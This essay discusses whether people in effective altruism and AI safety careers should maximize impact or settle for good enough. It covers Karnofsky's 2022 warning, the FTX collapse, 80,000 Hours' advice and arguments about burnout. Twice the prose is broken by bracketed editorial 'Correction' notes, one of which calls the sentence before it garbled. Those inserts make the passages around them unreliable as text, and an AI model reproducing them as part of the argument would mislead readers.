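# Satisficing or maximizing in effective altruism and AI safety careers: Holden Karnofsky's warning and the debate around it

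## What Karnofsky argued, and how he revised it after FTX

Someone who wants to do good through work can search for the career that would do the most good, or take one that does enough good and stop searching. The choice matters a great deal in effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find what helps others most and try to do it. William MacAskill, one of its founders, told the political writer Yascha Mounk that EA involves asking which careers would "enable me to have the biggest positive impact on the world". The nonprofit 80,000 Hours, named for the approximate number of working hours in a career, helps people answer that question and encourages them to aim high. Many of its readers go into AI safety, the research, security and policy work aimed at preventing advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes.

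In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon gave the less demanding approach the name "satisficing", which means setting a standard of "good enough" and accepting an option that meets it. Simon thought people do this because they lack the information and computing power to find the best option. Maximizing means seeking the option that makes some quantity, called the maximand, as large as possible. A strict maximizer puts that goal above all others. Offered two jobs, they take the one that does slightly more good, even if it ends their marriage. A satisficer who finds both jobs good enough can choose the one that is better for their marriage.

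In September 2022 Holden Karnofsky, one of EA's leading funders, argued against strict maximizing. He had cofounded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that save lives most cheaply, and was then running Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has given away billions of dollars. He joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025. According to the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *The most important century* (2025), he works there on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities in its models. His wife is a cofounder and the president of Anthropic, so he had a large financial stake in one of the employers when he later commented on careers in AI.

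### The argument of 2022

In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Karnofsky (2022) described changing his mind about EA's core idea, "do the most good possible". He had long held that critics should target the EA community as it was, because the idea itself seemed hard to dispute. He now thought the idea was dangerous if people took it too far.

Karnofsky reasoned from two premises. The first is that maximizing X means putting everything else aside for X, which is a terrible plan unless X is surely the right thing to pursue. If what really matters is a mixture of X and Y, someone strictly maximizing X will give up any amount of Y for the smallest gain in X and count the result as progress. Karnofsky compared this to a fear in AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals that people intend for them, that a powerful system pursuing almost the right goal is close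 to the worst case. The second premise is that EA's members want to maximize the good they do, but are confused about what "good" means, cannot reliably define or measure it, and disagree about it among themselves. They are therefore trying to maximize something without being sure it is the right thing to pursue.

Karnofsky expected that one result of EAs maximizing without reservation would be a bitterly divided community. Some EAs think that the more people there are in the far future, the better, while others, who prioritize preventing suffering, think nearly the opposite. If each camp pursued its goal without limits, learning that a stranger was an EA would be a reason to distrust them.

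He also expected maximizing to lead to dishonesty. Many EAs' best guess about what to maximize resembles utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. Utilitarians disagree about whether their theory tells them to break an inconvenient promise or exaggerate to help a good charity. Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that 80% of them thought it favoured honesty and 20% thought it did not. The 20% alone would make the community unusually untrustworthy, and because honesty works best where it is common, the other 80% might start to reconsider. The percentages were illustrative and not based on a survey. He also thought that people who derived every action from a single goal to maximize would tend to be bad friends and partners, because no available calculation reproduces all the rules of thumb that help people behave decently.

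In 2022, Karnofsky thought such conduct was no more common in EA than in comparable communities. He credited the members, most of whom were, in his view, reasonable people with mixed values who maximized less in their lives than their writing suggested. He thought the ideas themselves offered too little protection, which left the movement fragile as it grew. His remedy was moderation and pluralism, which means holding several values at once and pushing none of them to its limit.

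One objection is that a competent maximizer would foresee all these harms and avoid them, because distrust and lying reduce the amount of good in the world. Karnofsky addressed this in the body of the post and in an appendix. He granted that the harms would probably be bad for most goals that EAs might have. But he doubted that anyone could make the instrumental case for honesty so compelling that nearly everyone would accept it, and a minority who rejected it could do great damage. In the appendix, he also distinguished between holding a goal and promoting it. EA is a set of messages meant to spread widely as well as a theory, and someone can consistently believe that an outcome would be good and that urging thousands of people to maximize it would make it less likely. He also said that he valued honesty partly for its own sake, and would be uneasy with any argument against it however good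 the reasoning looked.

A commenter called ThomasW connected the point in the appendix to earlier philosophy. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that a moral theory can be self-effacing, meaning that it may be true and yet, by its own standard, things may go better if most people believe something else. A century earlier, Henry Sidgwick had drawn the awkward consequence that utilitarians might have to keep some of their conclusions secret. Karnofsky's proposal avoids this secrecy, because he wanted EAs to say openly that they hold other values too.

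The post comes closest to career advice when it describes a typical EA, who takes a job at an organisation with an unusually important mission, gives an unusual amount to carefully chosen charities, perhaps eats less meat, and otherwise lives much as before. Karnofsky was glad of this, and nervous about circles in which people "show off" how little moderation they accept and how much they will sacrifice. He did not say how many hours anyone should work or how long to search for a better job. His argument does not automatically extend to those questions, since a person can look very hard for the best job without lying to anybody. He did give career advice in an earlier podcast interview, *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, where he recommended becoming excellent at something even if it did not lead to an EA job, because excellent people come to know and influence others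 like them.

### What readers objected

Karnofsky did not reply in the comments, though his post and later statements contain answers to most of them. A commenter named Ardenlk disagreed with him, arguing that EAs are under more pressure to be moderate than to be extreme. Ardenlk said that they want people to like them, grew up with ordinary morality, want families and holidays, and worry about embarrassing the movement by seeming weird. Ardenlk named only three pressures in the other direction, which were that EAs want to look hard-core, that they want to feel special, and that EA attracts people who follow arguments wherever they lead. On this view, EAs risk losing their ambition, and telling them to moderate themselves pushes them further in the direction they were already drifting.

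That may well be true of the average member, but Karnofsky's argument depends only on a minority, and the pressures differ from place to place. Another commenter, MichelJusten, gave AI safety circles in Berkeley as an example of a setting where maximizing wins approval and dissent is hard, especially for young people. Nobody in the exchange had measurements, so both sides were relying on impressions.

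Ardenlk raised a further objection, which I find harder to dismiss on Karnofsky's behalf than the point about pressure.

[Correction: the sentence above is garbled and should read only "Ardenlk had a further objection, and it cuts deeper."]

People who are unsure what the good is will hedge, prefer plans that look sound on many views, and avoid alienating those who might correct them. Confusion about what to maximize, which Karnofsky listed as part of the danger, would then be the safeguard. Ardenlk compared it to computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal to make AI systems safe by leaving them uncertain about their goals. The commenter Charlie_Guthmann made a related point in terms of expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A maximizer ignores other things only when certain that they do not matter. Anyone less certain can weight each moral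 view, score an act on each, and choose the act with the highest weighted total.

Suppose a person gives 10% weight to a view on which some act is worth 10⁵⁰ future lives, and 90% to a view on which only people alive today count. If both views go on one scale, the first contributes 10⁴⁹ lives to the sum and the second at most a few billion, so the person's doubt about the first view makes no practical difference. Decision theorists call this kind of result fanaticism, meaning that small chances of vast value dominate the choice. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), an interview for 80,000 Hours' podcast, Karnofsky declines to add the views together. Because he is less than half persuaded of the utilitarian outlook, he would let it direct less than half of a large pot of money. He admits that the split is somewhat arbitrary, but it keeps one view from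 controlling all the money.

Richard Y Chappell, who helped write the website utilitarianism.net, objected that the problem is maximizing badly. He agreed that crude calculation is a real risk, but preferred to counter it by stressing the practical reasons for maximizers to cooperate, as utilitarians from John Stuart Mill to R. M. Hare had done. He believed the principles were right and that honesty required him to say so. He also feared that attacks on them would strengthen views he thought harmful. Michael_PJ argued that if a way of deciding leads to worse outcomes, that is a good consequentialist reason to decide differently.

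As a defence of the principle this seems to me correct, or at least Karnofsky's post contains nothing that refutes it.

[Correction: in the sentence above, for "seems to me correct" read "seems correct".]

Karnofsky objects to what happens when a movement teaches the principle to many people of varying judgement, and the appendix's argument holds on that point. The commenter kokotajlod added that others must be able to believe in a person's integrity, which is hard when that person says honesty is right only because it happens to maximize value every time. In June 2025, Chappell insisted in the same thread that a thorough utilitarian can have genuine integrity. Both sides want much the same conduct, but they disagree about whether EAs can pass on the goal and its safeguards together.

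### FTX and the revision

Ten weeks after the post, in November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had set out to earn as much as he could to give it away, and had become one of EA's largest donors. Customers rushed to withdraw their money and found that billions of dollars had gone to his trading firm. FTX filed for bankruptcy, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

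In a March 2023 comment on the EA Forum, Karnofsky wrote that he was more worried than before about the dynamics he had described. He would leave most of the post as it was, but would rewrite the section on how EA avoids the pitfalls, which he now found too reassuring. He had also raised his estimate of the harm that a small number of bad actors can do, and regretted not having done more to help the community identify them. He admitted that before FTX collapsed, he had been drifting towards less caution in grantmaking, partly because people around FTX seemed to be succeeding that way and partly, he thought, from peer pressure.

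The FTX fraud supports Karnofsky's claim that a few people can do enormous damage, which he relied on when he dismissed "just maximize correctly". However, one fraud cannot show that EAs behave worse than others on average, and people still dispute how much of Bankman-Fried's conduct came from moral conviction and how much from ordinary recklessness.

In January 2023 he had also spoken more directly about working hours. *How to reform effective altruism after SBF*, a forum post about his interview with Vox, quotes him as saying that a basically normal person, with a full life and a job at which they work about as hard as many others do, can do a huge amount of good. He also said that "do the most good possible" is a good idea in moderation.

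### The unfinished case against "hard-core utilitarianism"

In the March comment, Karnofsky said he hoped to write a detailed intellectual case against what he called hard-core utilitarianism, since he doubted that EAs would change their values just because he asked. He does not appear to have published it. The fullest public version is his 2023 interview with Wiblin and Harris, in which he said that one draft would probably stay private and that another, a dialogue, might never come out.

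Karnofsky had himself laid out the case for a systematic, broadly utilitarian morality in *Future-proof ethics*, as the best hope of escaping the prejudices of one's own time. He accepts the modest rule that when two options are really comparable, we should choose the one that helps more people more. But he rejects the further claim that all good things can be measured on a single scale, so that preventing malaria, helping farmed chickens and making future lives possible have one correct ranking.

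He offered Wiblin and Harris a thought experiment against that claim. An asteroid is about to destroy Cleveland, which would not affect the long-run future, and 35 cents would stop it. A strict utilitarian who thinks the 35 cents would do more good if donated to reduce existential risk must let the city die. Almost nobody would, and Karnofsky concluded that even self-described hard-core utilitarians do not fully believe their theory. This is evidence about what people believe, and a determined utilitarian could reply that people are wrong.

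His more technical argument attacks impartiality, the requirement to care equally about any two identical people, wherever they are. If there is some chance that the universe is infinite, a donated dollar may help infinitely many people and harm infinitely many. The donation looks terrible if these people are ordered so that one gains for every thousand who lose, but the same people can be reordered so that a thousand gain for every one who loses. Someone who is impartial can't prefer either order, and so can't judge whether the donation is good. Karnofsky would drop impartiality and accept caring more about some people than others. Wiblin replied that nobody has justified induction either, yet everyone still uses it. For a person comparing two jobs, the infinite case probably matters less than the modest rule, because the practical difficulty is knowing when two options are comparable at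 all.

Karnofsky addressed that problem in July 2025, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He advises people to list the options that could plausibly be best for impact, then choose among them by personal fit and by how much energy they feel for the work. Past a certain point, he said, estimates of impact are so noisy that they add little to people's sense of where they will thrive. This is close to satisficing on impact, although he also expects people to do their best work where they fit. He said the thought of people forcing themselves into jobs they hate because the theory favours those jobs "scares me on many levels". He thinks AI is probably the most important field to work in, but not by orders of magnitude, because he sees a barely better than even chance that any one person's efforts there will help rather than harm.

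In 2026 his public writing seems to have turned to other topics, such as Anthropic's revised safety rules, which he discussed in a February post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. His 2025 advice was not a plea for low ambition. He told 80,000 Hours that he was comfortable calling it "insane" for people who worry about AI to have never even looked for a job in AI safety.

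## The case for aiming at the best career and working intensely

Karnofsky's advice to choose by fit from a list of promising options leaves open how ambitious those options should be. The standard argument for aiming high is 80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious*. It opens by cautioning that more than 75% of top-division American college basketball players expected to turn professional, but only 2% did. 80,000 Hours therefore does not recommend ambition to everyone, but it thinks people who want to do good have four reasons to aim higher than the norm.

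### Betting on the upside

Helping two people is twice as good as helping one, but most personal goals have diminishing returns. Ten new friends are not twice as good as five, and most people would take a certain $10 million over a 20% chance of $100 million, even though the gamble pays $20 million on average. Someone who aims to help others has less reason to avoid risk. A 10% chance of saving 200 lives saves 20 on average, while a 90% chance of saving 10 saves 9, so the riskier option is better even though it has a 90% chance of saving nobody. That may be hard for one person to accept, but if a thousand people faced the same choice independently, the riskier option would save about 20,000 lives in total and the safer one about 9,000.

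The comparison depends heavily on the 10% estimate. The long shot stays ahead as long as its true chance of success is above 4.5%, which holds even if the estimate is double the true figure. But the basketball players overestimated their chances about 37-fold, and with an error that large the long shot would fall behind, saving roughly half a life in expectation.

80,000 Hours also argues that outcomes are very uneven. In research and entrepreneurship, the most successful people often account for a significant share of what the whole field achieves, so much of the expected value of entering such a field comes from the small chance of becoming one of them. The organisation advises readers to compare the "upside scenario" of each path, meaning the best 5% or 10% of the ways it could turn out, and to seriously consider the path whose upside scenario is best. Using the same percentile for every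 path makes the comparison fair because it holds the odds constant. But the method ignores the remaining outcomes, so it works only where impact is very uneven.

Aiming high can also show people what they are good at. Those who try something difficult may discover that they are excellent at it, and if not, they can usually return to something like their old position. The organisation's advisers have seen people apply for jobs that seemed out of reach, get them and excel.

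Finally, long shots are neglected. If an official funds five projects, each with a 10% chance of an amazing result, all five will fail about 59% of the time. The official will then probably lose their job, even if the bets were good. 80,000 Hours has the impression that such incentives make most people and institutions trying to do good too cautious, which leaves less competition for the most ambitious projects. Founding a nonprofit with a $100 million budget is harder than founding one with a $10 million budget, but perhaps not ten times harder.

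### Where the ambition stops

80,000 Hours' slogan is "limit downsides, then target upsides". It advises readers to imagine the worst 10% of outcomes for each path, change or drop any path that could badly damage the world or their own lives, and only then look for the best upside. Bill Gates made sure he could return to Harvard when he left to start Microsoft, so the move was less of a gamble than it looked. Savings, good health and strong relationships put people in a better position to take risks later. 80,000 Hours also tells readers to avoid careers that could do significant harm, even if they think the good would outweigh it.

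This already concedes part of Karnofsky's point. A strict maximizer could accept a ban on harmful careers only as a rule of thumb, and the advice to "'satisfice' your personal goals, but be ambitious about your impact" only as a way to stay productive. 80,000 Hours does argue that people who keep their health can keep trying until they succeed. But it also calls caution about one's personal life perfectly reasonable, which suggests that a good life matters in itself.

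The split is easy to apply to money, which people can divide between themselves and others. A job is harder to divide because a single choice fixes the hours, city, salary and colleagues, and so determines both a person's impact and much of their private life. One way to keep the split is to rule out every job that would push health, income or family life below an acceptable minimum, then take whichever remaining job has the most impact. This rule is coherent and protects people from disaster. But if two jobs both clear the minimum, a person following the rule must always choose the one with slightly more impact, even if the other would leave far more time for their children. Above the minimum, this is still strict maximizing, so Karnofsky's objection still applies.

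Benjamin Todd, who cofounded 80,000 Hours, has described a method that handles this case better. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast interview from May 2026, he compares jobs on five things: impact, personal fit, what the job would teach someone about their options, job satisfaction together with other personal goals, and "career capital", meaning the skills, connections and credentials that help in later work. Personal goals count in their own right and can decide a close call. On EconTalk (2026), an economics podcast, he said he thinks of his life as several spheres, only one of which is making the world better, and tries to do what is best within each. This doesn't settle how many hours each sphere gets.

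80,000 Hours lists several objections to its own advice. Estimates of upside scenarios are so uncertain that the path that looks best will probably look worse on closer study. Thinking about upsides can make big risks feel justified. Some people find long shots demotivating, and may look back on a career with little to show for it. Power may corrupt those who succeed, especially in finance or politics. The organisation answers the worry about risk by putting downsides first, but this relies on ambitious people to recognise the downsides, and Bankman-Fried either missed or ignored them. It concludes that underconfident people should aim higher and that the most overconfident should make more realistic plans, though overconfident people are the least likely to know which group they belong to.

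### Searching, then stopping

None of this requires people to search for ever, and the organisation's staff have warned against doing so. In September 2023 Alex Lawsen, who had worked there as a career adviser, discussed ten common mistakes with Luisa Rodriguez on an 80,000 Hours podcast. Several come from trying too hard to find the best option. People treat the website's rankings as orders, insist on having the most impact this year, put off starting anything until they are certain, or keep looking for something better while in a good job. Rodriguez had made the last mistake herself. For six or seven years she never kept a job longer than 12 months, partly because each new opening seemed more important and ignoring it felt selfish. Lawsen meets others who stay in their jobs but spend their energy applying for new ones and feeling guilty.

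He advises people to decide in advance how much research is reasonable, then choose the option that looks best and stick with it for a fixed period, perhaps a couple of years for someone established or a week for someone testing a first idea. He compares this to rowing alone, facing backwards. A rower who stops now and then to check the map will get further than one who tries to hold the map and the oars at once. He thinks research should rarely take even a fifth as long as the work that follows.

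In the comments on 80,000 Hours' summary of the interview, a reader suggested that Lawsen might have reached his next job, at Open Philanthropy, a year or two sooner if he had spent a day a week exploring. Lawsen replied that giving up 20% of his time would have been a huge mistake, and that the job had come up when he was not looking. He settles for a good-enough search because he expects that policy to maximize his impact, and his reason, that gathering information takes time, is close to Simon's.

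Todd's book *80,000 Hours*, a 2026 rewrite of his 2016 guide, also presents career choice as a high-stakes decision but recommends a limited search. Publishers Weekly's review quotes him calling how people use their 80,000 working hours "the most important decision you'll ever make" and urging readers to "get good at something that helps others". But he told EconTalk that the title is a little misleading, because a career is a series of next steps and people can build a good one without knowing where it leads. He suggests exploring a few paths, building valuable skills and then applying them to big, neglected problems, for a sufficient salary rather than the highest one. He recommends choosing between promising options based on personal fit.

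He is also wary of convenient conclusions. An ambitious search for the most impactful job can end in the one the person already wanted. He told the Cognitive Revolution that anyone who decides their most impactful job is at a famous, fast-growing, high-paying AI company should question their motives.

### "Fighting like hell"

In February 2026 a career adviser at 80,000 Hours, writing in a personal capacity, made a much more demanding case. He had held about 500 advising calls in the previous year, and callers often asked how good they needed to become and how many hours it would take. He answered that ambition should match the scale of the problem. Preventable diseases kill millions of people a year and AI might soon cause a catastrophe, so he argued that people who care about these problems should aim much higher and work much harder than average. He wrote that the "gravity well" of a good-enough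 career pulls everyone down by default, himself included.

His models of effort were people whose goals or conduct he partly disliked: Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia; the US president Lyndon Johnson; and Jiro Ono, a sushi chef who hardly saw his sons when they were children. He thought most extreme ambition is wasted on wealth and status, and he wanted altruists to acquire a fraction of it.

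The adviser was most insistent about AI. In 1948 the writer C. S. Lewis said that if the atomic bomb came, it should find people doing "sensible and human things". The adviser accepted this for most people, but wrote that the future should find those working on AI "fighting like hell". He thinks they have an obligation because so few others can influence what happens.

He cautioned that burnout is real and horrible, and that an hour of deliberate practice a day for a year achieves more than a couple of frantic weekends. He added that for every Huang, a thousand founders failed and wrecked their marriages for nothing. He also said that some readers need the opposite advice, and that he himself works far less than 14 hours a day.

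The adviser gave his fullest answer to a commenter who agreed with most of the practical advice but disliked the examples. The commenter argued that good judgment, trust and coordination are scarcer than individual drive, and that Johnson's lying and Huang's rages destroy the trust people need to work together. The commenter also worried that talented young readers might take away a crude message about maximizing. A college student wrote that the comment had voiced their own unease. The adviser largely agreed. He wanted readers to make judgment and cooperation part of their ambition, and was sorry that stories about ruthless people spread more easily. He thought an essay about altruists such as Fred Hollows, whose work enabled millions of cataract operations, would have attracted far less interest outside EA. That is a fair point about publicity, but it does not answer the worry about young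 readers, since they are the people the vivid stories reach.

Another commenter had noticed that working 60 to 70 hours a week for long periods narrows attention. The commenter's friends who did so had drifted from the problems they cared about to easier ones nearby, such as building a commercial product with several AI agents instead of studying how to make them safe. An AI researcher similarly writes in Interconnects' *Burning out* that overwork forces people into narrower and less creative approaches. If they are right, long hours can lead people to choose worse problems, and the adviser himself often considered the choice of problem more important than speed. Someone suggested working hard for a quarter and then taking a week to reconsider, which is a faster version of Lawsen's rowing policy.

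The adviser's essay also argues from competition. He wrote that people who try to fix what markets get wrong are swimming upstream against people like Huang. Mint's *AI Workers Are Putting In 100-Hour Weeks in Tech Arms Race* reports that top researchers and executives at the biggest AI labs regularly work 80 to 100 hours a week. AEI's *When Human Fatigue Becomes AI's Weakest Link* (2025) describes founders who press for 70 to 80 hours a week or more because they see no prize for reaching human-level AI second.

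But safety workers cannot match this by working longer. Todd estimates that 1,000 or 2,000 people work full time on the risk of losing control of AI, and that between 100,000 and a million work on making it more capable, which is at least 50 times as many. If everyone in the first group doubled their hours, the gap would still be at least 25-fold. One commenter argued that extra hours can multiply a person's output by two or three at most, whereas choosing a better target can multiply it by ten. Competition is therefore a stronger argument for choosing well than for working 80 hours a week.

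### A pace for a few decisive years

The best argument for intensity is that a pace nobody could keep up for 40 years may be reasonable if only the next few years matter. Todd said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026 that he plans around three scenarios. In the fastest, AI companies automate their own research within a couple of years, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to do almost any job people can do at a computer, arrives around 2028 to 2030. In the second, automated research arrives in the early 2030s. In the slowest, progress stalls, possibly for decades.

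Todd thinks young people should generally aim at somewhat later years than the fastest scenario, while established people can concentrate on the near term. Some people think everyone should act as if the fastest scenario were true, because the world would be least prepared and each person's help would count most. Todd replies that many people can do little that soon. A student might not have graduated by 2029, whereas someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much. He thinks most people should feel "quite a bit of urgency" without acting as if only the next three years matter.

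Todd recommends planning over five or ten years, and thinks training is still worthwhile over such a period. He gives the example of a year of training that makes someone 20% more productive, and says they would make up for that year in about four or five years. This is slightly optimistic, because someone who produces nothing during the training year needs five more years of work to catch up. To break even within five years, including the training year, they would need a 25% gain, since four years at 1.25 times the old rate equal five at the old rate. Todd adds that many people can improve by more than 20%, so his conclusion probably stands.

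The same kind of calculation applies to working hours. Suppose one person works 60 hours a week and burns out completely after three years, while another works 40 hours a week and carries on. With 50 working weeks a year, the first has worked 9,000 hours after three years and the second 6,000. The second catches up four and a half years after they both started, just short of Todd's shortest planning period. But if the first person recovers after a year off and returns at 40 hours a week, they stay 1,000 hours ahead. The case for intensity therefore depends on whether people recover from burnout as well as on when AGI arrives. It also assumes that the 60th hour is as useful as the 40th.

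*Advice to a new EA org employee*, an EA Forum post from no later than August 2022, warns a friend joining an ambitious organisation, where people expected advanced AI soon, that it "is not trying to guard you against burnout". The friend would have to decide how much protection they needed. A commenter thought this a poor policy even if AGI were five years away, because people with great responsibility make worse decisions when their mental health suffers. The reply was that the choice between 40 and 60 hours a week is not obvious, because longer hours probably raise the risk of burnout, but people get much more done until they burn out, and corporate lawyers and junior doctors work such hours for years. The commenter pointed out that employers can also watch for warning signs, tell people to take breaks and pay for support without shortening the week. This seems right, and it weakens the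 case for leaving the matter to employees. A short deadline might justify long hours, but it also makes these measures more valuable, since a team has less time to replace anyone it loses.

Lawsen doubts that AI timelines should change most career plans. He said timelines would have to be "really, really, really short" before people should give up long-term preparation and do whatever has the most impact per month, partly because he expects researchers to do most of the useful work on AI alignment very close to the arrival of AGI. If so, someone who burns out two years earlier will miss the period they were sacrificing themselves for. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an interview with Wiblin, grants that work aimed at short timelines has special advantages because it is more concrete and more neglected, but he thinks timelines are uncertain enough to call for a balanced portfolio of approaches.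 A field can maintain that balance more easily than one person can, because some people can work intensely now while others pace themselves for the 2030s.

Four years after the forum exchange, the problem remained. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* draws on its writer's summer of 2026 at Constellation, where people from many of the main AI safety organisations work. The writer saw a fair amount of burnout, heard similar concerns from people across the field, and wondered whether a movement that thinks so hard about recruiting people thinks as carefully about what happens to them afterwards.

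## The case for a good-enough career and a life with several goals

If an engineer does useful work at an AI safety nonprofit but keeps hearing about openings elsewhere, friends who tell her to settle might mean four different things. One thinks she has searched long enough and should focus on her current job. Another thinks it would be fine for her to move to an easier job that does less good. A third thinks her marriage and her choir matter whether or not they help her work. A fourth thinks she should do all the good she can, which in practice means sleeping, keeping promises and taking weekends off.

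People confuse these four claims because all of them can lead to the same ordinary-looking life. But someone who wants to do the most good possible can agree that she should stop searching and that she should rest, since searching takes time and exhausted people work badly. She cannot agree that she may do less good, unless "less" means less of something she was measuring badly. She can only partly accept that some goals need no justification by impact, by seeking the most good within one share of her life and pursuing other goals in the rest.

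### Stopping the search

In a 2021 career guide for longtermists, people who give great weight to the long-run future, Karnofsky made a case for ranking jobs less finely. He organised the guide around "aptitudes", such as running organisations, communicating ideas or securing information, which people can build in many jobs. Whether a particular role is open depends a lot on luck, but he thought someone learning to communicate, for example, could judge their progress fairly well within two or three years. He guessed that differences in impact within an aptitude are mostly much larger than differences between aptitudes. In his view, someone outstanding at anything on his list probably has enormous expected impact, more than someone barely holding on to a job that looks ideal on paper. One of his rules of thumb was to choose an aptitude for which as few people as possible are more in demand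 than you are.

The summary of *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass* calls this perspective very different from 80,000 Hours' own, although Todd's current emphasis on personal fit has narrowed the gap. One reader of the guide came away with the idea of living as normal while building a few skills, but later decided that AI alignment would probably go unsolved if many people did this. Karnofsky, however, was telling people to stop comparing fields and become excellent in one, which is demanding.

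If the engineer wants to do the most good, how long she should search depends on whether far better jobs exist and whether she could recognise one. Suppose her job does 100 units of good a year, she has ten working years left, and she would lose about 8 units by spending a month searching full-time. If that month gives her a 5% chance of finding a job that is 10% better, the expected gain over the ten years is 5 units, so she should stop. She should carry on if it gives her a 1% chance of finding a job ten times as good, because the expected gain is then 90 units.

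EAs had a similar argument about charities soon after Karnofsky's 2022 post. A critic on the EA Forum complained that "doing good better", the title of MacAskill's first book, had turned into "doing good best". They thought spending 1% of EA's giving on the search for better causes was obviously right, 10% was defensible and 50% was unreasonable. A commenter replied that the best opportunities are so much better than the rest that one charity in the 99th percentile probably beats two in the 90th, and that only people determined to maximize will find those opportunities. The critic agreed that this was true when GiveWell started, but said that by 2022 an hour on GiveWell's website would let a donor rule out most of the poor options. The choice was then between funding something better than 99.9% of the alternatives and waiting for something better than 99.99%. Job seekers have no equivalent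 of GiveWell's website, so they may need to search longer than donors.

They also have reason to distrust the top-ranked option. *We can do better than argmax* (2022), an essay Jan Kulveit wrote with a colleague, is named after the mathematical function that picks the input with the highest output. If estimates are noisy, the highest-scoring option is likely to be overestimated. People who always follow the top score also crowd into one field, neglect to explore others, and switch whenever the ranking changes. The writers had seen people lose years to such switches.

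They proposed that the community use a "softmax" instead, which spreads people across options in proportion to e^(v/T), where v is an option's estimated value and T, the "temperature", is higher when the estimates are less reliable. If three fields score 10, 9 and 7, they get roughly 70%, 26% and 4% of the people when T is 1, and 42%, 35% and 23% when T is 5. As people learn more, the temperature falls and more of them go to the top option. Under this proposal, nobody has to choose a job by lottery, and someone in the second-ranked field can work there with a clear conscience because the best allocation puts some people there.

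The writers conceded that a maximizer can account for all this by asking which allocation of people does the most good. One commenter, who thought AI safety had too few talented EAs, feared that readers would treat the essay as a reason to stay out of the field. The reply was that AI safety needs more people worldwide but already occupies too large a share of EAs.

### Maximizing by rules that include rest

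Toby Ord, one of EA's founders, wrote his doctoral thesis on a related idea. In a 2023 interview, *Toby Ord on the perils of maximising the good that you do*, he distinguishes the standard that makes an act right from the method people should use to decide. Someone who wants a happy life and asks every morning which cereal would make them happiest will probably end up less happy than someone who just eats breakfast. Similarly, people who calculate the consequences of every act will tend to favour themselves. They might conclude that a friend's possession would create more happiness in their own hands and "swipe it on the way out the door". Utilitarians have warned against this method for over 200 years. By their own standard, people should decide in whatever way leads to the best results, even if that means deciding as a follower of Kant would.

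In a talk at EA's main conference that February, Ord suggested starting from common-sense morality, because it draws on thousands of years of experience of what works. He said that anyone with a clever reason to depart from it should discuss the idea with friends and listen to critics, since most new moral ideas are wrong.

Spencer Greenberg, founder of ClearerThinking.org, makes a similar case for rest. He told Rodriguez (2026) that even an athlete who cares only about winning the Olympics does not train as hard as possible every day, because muscles need to recover. He thinks people who work frantically out of fear and then collapse achieve less, even by their own standards.

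This lets an altruist live decently without giving up any ambition, but it creates a problem for a movement. In *Esoteric Altruism*, Sebo (2024) observes that EA is a practical project, whereas utilitarianism is a moral theory. That makes EA less vulnerable to the objection that it demands too much, but perhaps more vulnerable to the objection that nobody should accept it in practice. This is close to Karnofsky's worry about urging thousands of people to maximize.

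Justifying rest by its effect on work also creates a psychological problem, because a weekend that doesn't make Monday more productive then needs another excuse. An EA Forum essay from August 2023 used the name "impact obsession" for a state in which no amount of good feels like enough, rest always needs an excuse, and people's self-worth depends on their results. The reasoning that leads to this state starts from a true claim about the value of saving the next life. A commenter who defended maximizing wrote that even after someone has saved a hundred lives, saving one more is just as important: "You're not done." A tired person can easily hear that as a judgment on themselves.

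Rodriguez told Greenberg that guilt seemed to her the right response to not doing more. He answered that guilt is "dirty fuel", a term he borrowed from Stephen Zerfas. People are afraid to give it up because it often works, he said, but it wears them out. He suggested trying other motives on small tasks first, such as working with a friend or looking forward to a reward. When he asked her to imagine a dial that controlled her fear, she said she would turn it way down, though not to zero.

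The narrator of *Effective Altruism and Meaning in Life*, a partly satirical first-person essay from 2019, took a well-paid job to donate, as EA advice then recommended. The advice changed, and EAs began to admire people who worked directly on problems such as AI safety. On many Fridays the narrator left work at a six-figure job, walked to a nearby park and cried about how meaningless the job seemed. Quitting did not help, because hundreds of people were applying for the same few positions. The narrator eventually realised that the mistake was to draw nearly all of life's meaning from success on 80,000 Hours' priority paths. That success depended on employers and on changing advice, so the narrator could work hard, follow the guidance and still feel worthless.

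Another EA, who wrote in 2022 about a period of total devotion, suspected that the stress of maximizing had led to a gut illness. We can't tell from two people's stories how common the pattern is, but they suggest why permission to rest may not help someone who still thinks of rest as a way to keep working.

### Goals that need no excuse

Julia Wise, who worked for years on the EA community's health, argues in *You have more than one goal, and that's fine* that people can have goals besides doing the most good. She writes that newcomers to EA events often worry that someone will judge everything they do by its cost-effectiveness. She understands why, because many young EAs think cost-effectiveness should govern their whole lives, and she once thought so herself. She suggests being clear about which goal each decision serves. When she gives to a friend's fundraiser, she does it to support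 the friend, and the money comes from the same budget as coffee with friends. She keeps a separate budget for doing the most good and is strict about cost-effectiveness there.

Greenberg calls his version "valuism". He advises people to work out what they value for its own sake, act effectively to create it, and balance those values instead of putting one moral goal above the rest. On this view, the engineer's choir would be worth her time even if it made her a slightly worse engineer.

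This can reduce a person's impact. In a 2022 EA Forum post, a graduate student who was about to spend a year trying out careers described how he planned to deal with that. He imagined a button that would make him take the impact-maximizing action for the rest of his life, whatever the personal cost. Many of the longtermists he talked to said they would press it. He would not, because he valued enjoying his life and work for their own sake. He drew his possible careers as points in a tilted ellipse, with impact on the horizontal axis and his own overall preference on the vertical. The highest point was well to the right of his default, an academic career in a field with little impact, so he could increase both by moving towards EA. Past that point, more impact would mean a life he considered worse.

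He worried less about being talked into a miserable job than about changing until he no longer minded it. If a year among people who cared only about impact made him stop enjoying everything else, he would give up nothing by taking the miserable job. So he listed things he cared about outside EA and planned to check whether he still cared about them. Caring less about his family would be a warning sign. He later joined the theory team at ARC, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, and said he was lucky to find the work both fascinating and about as impactful as anything he could do.

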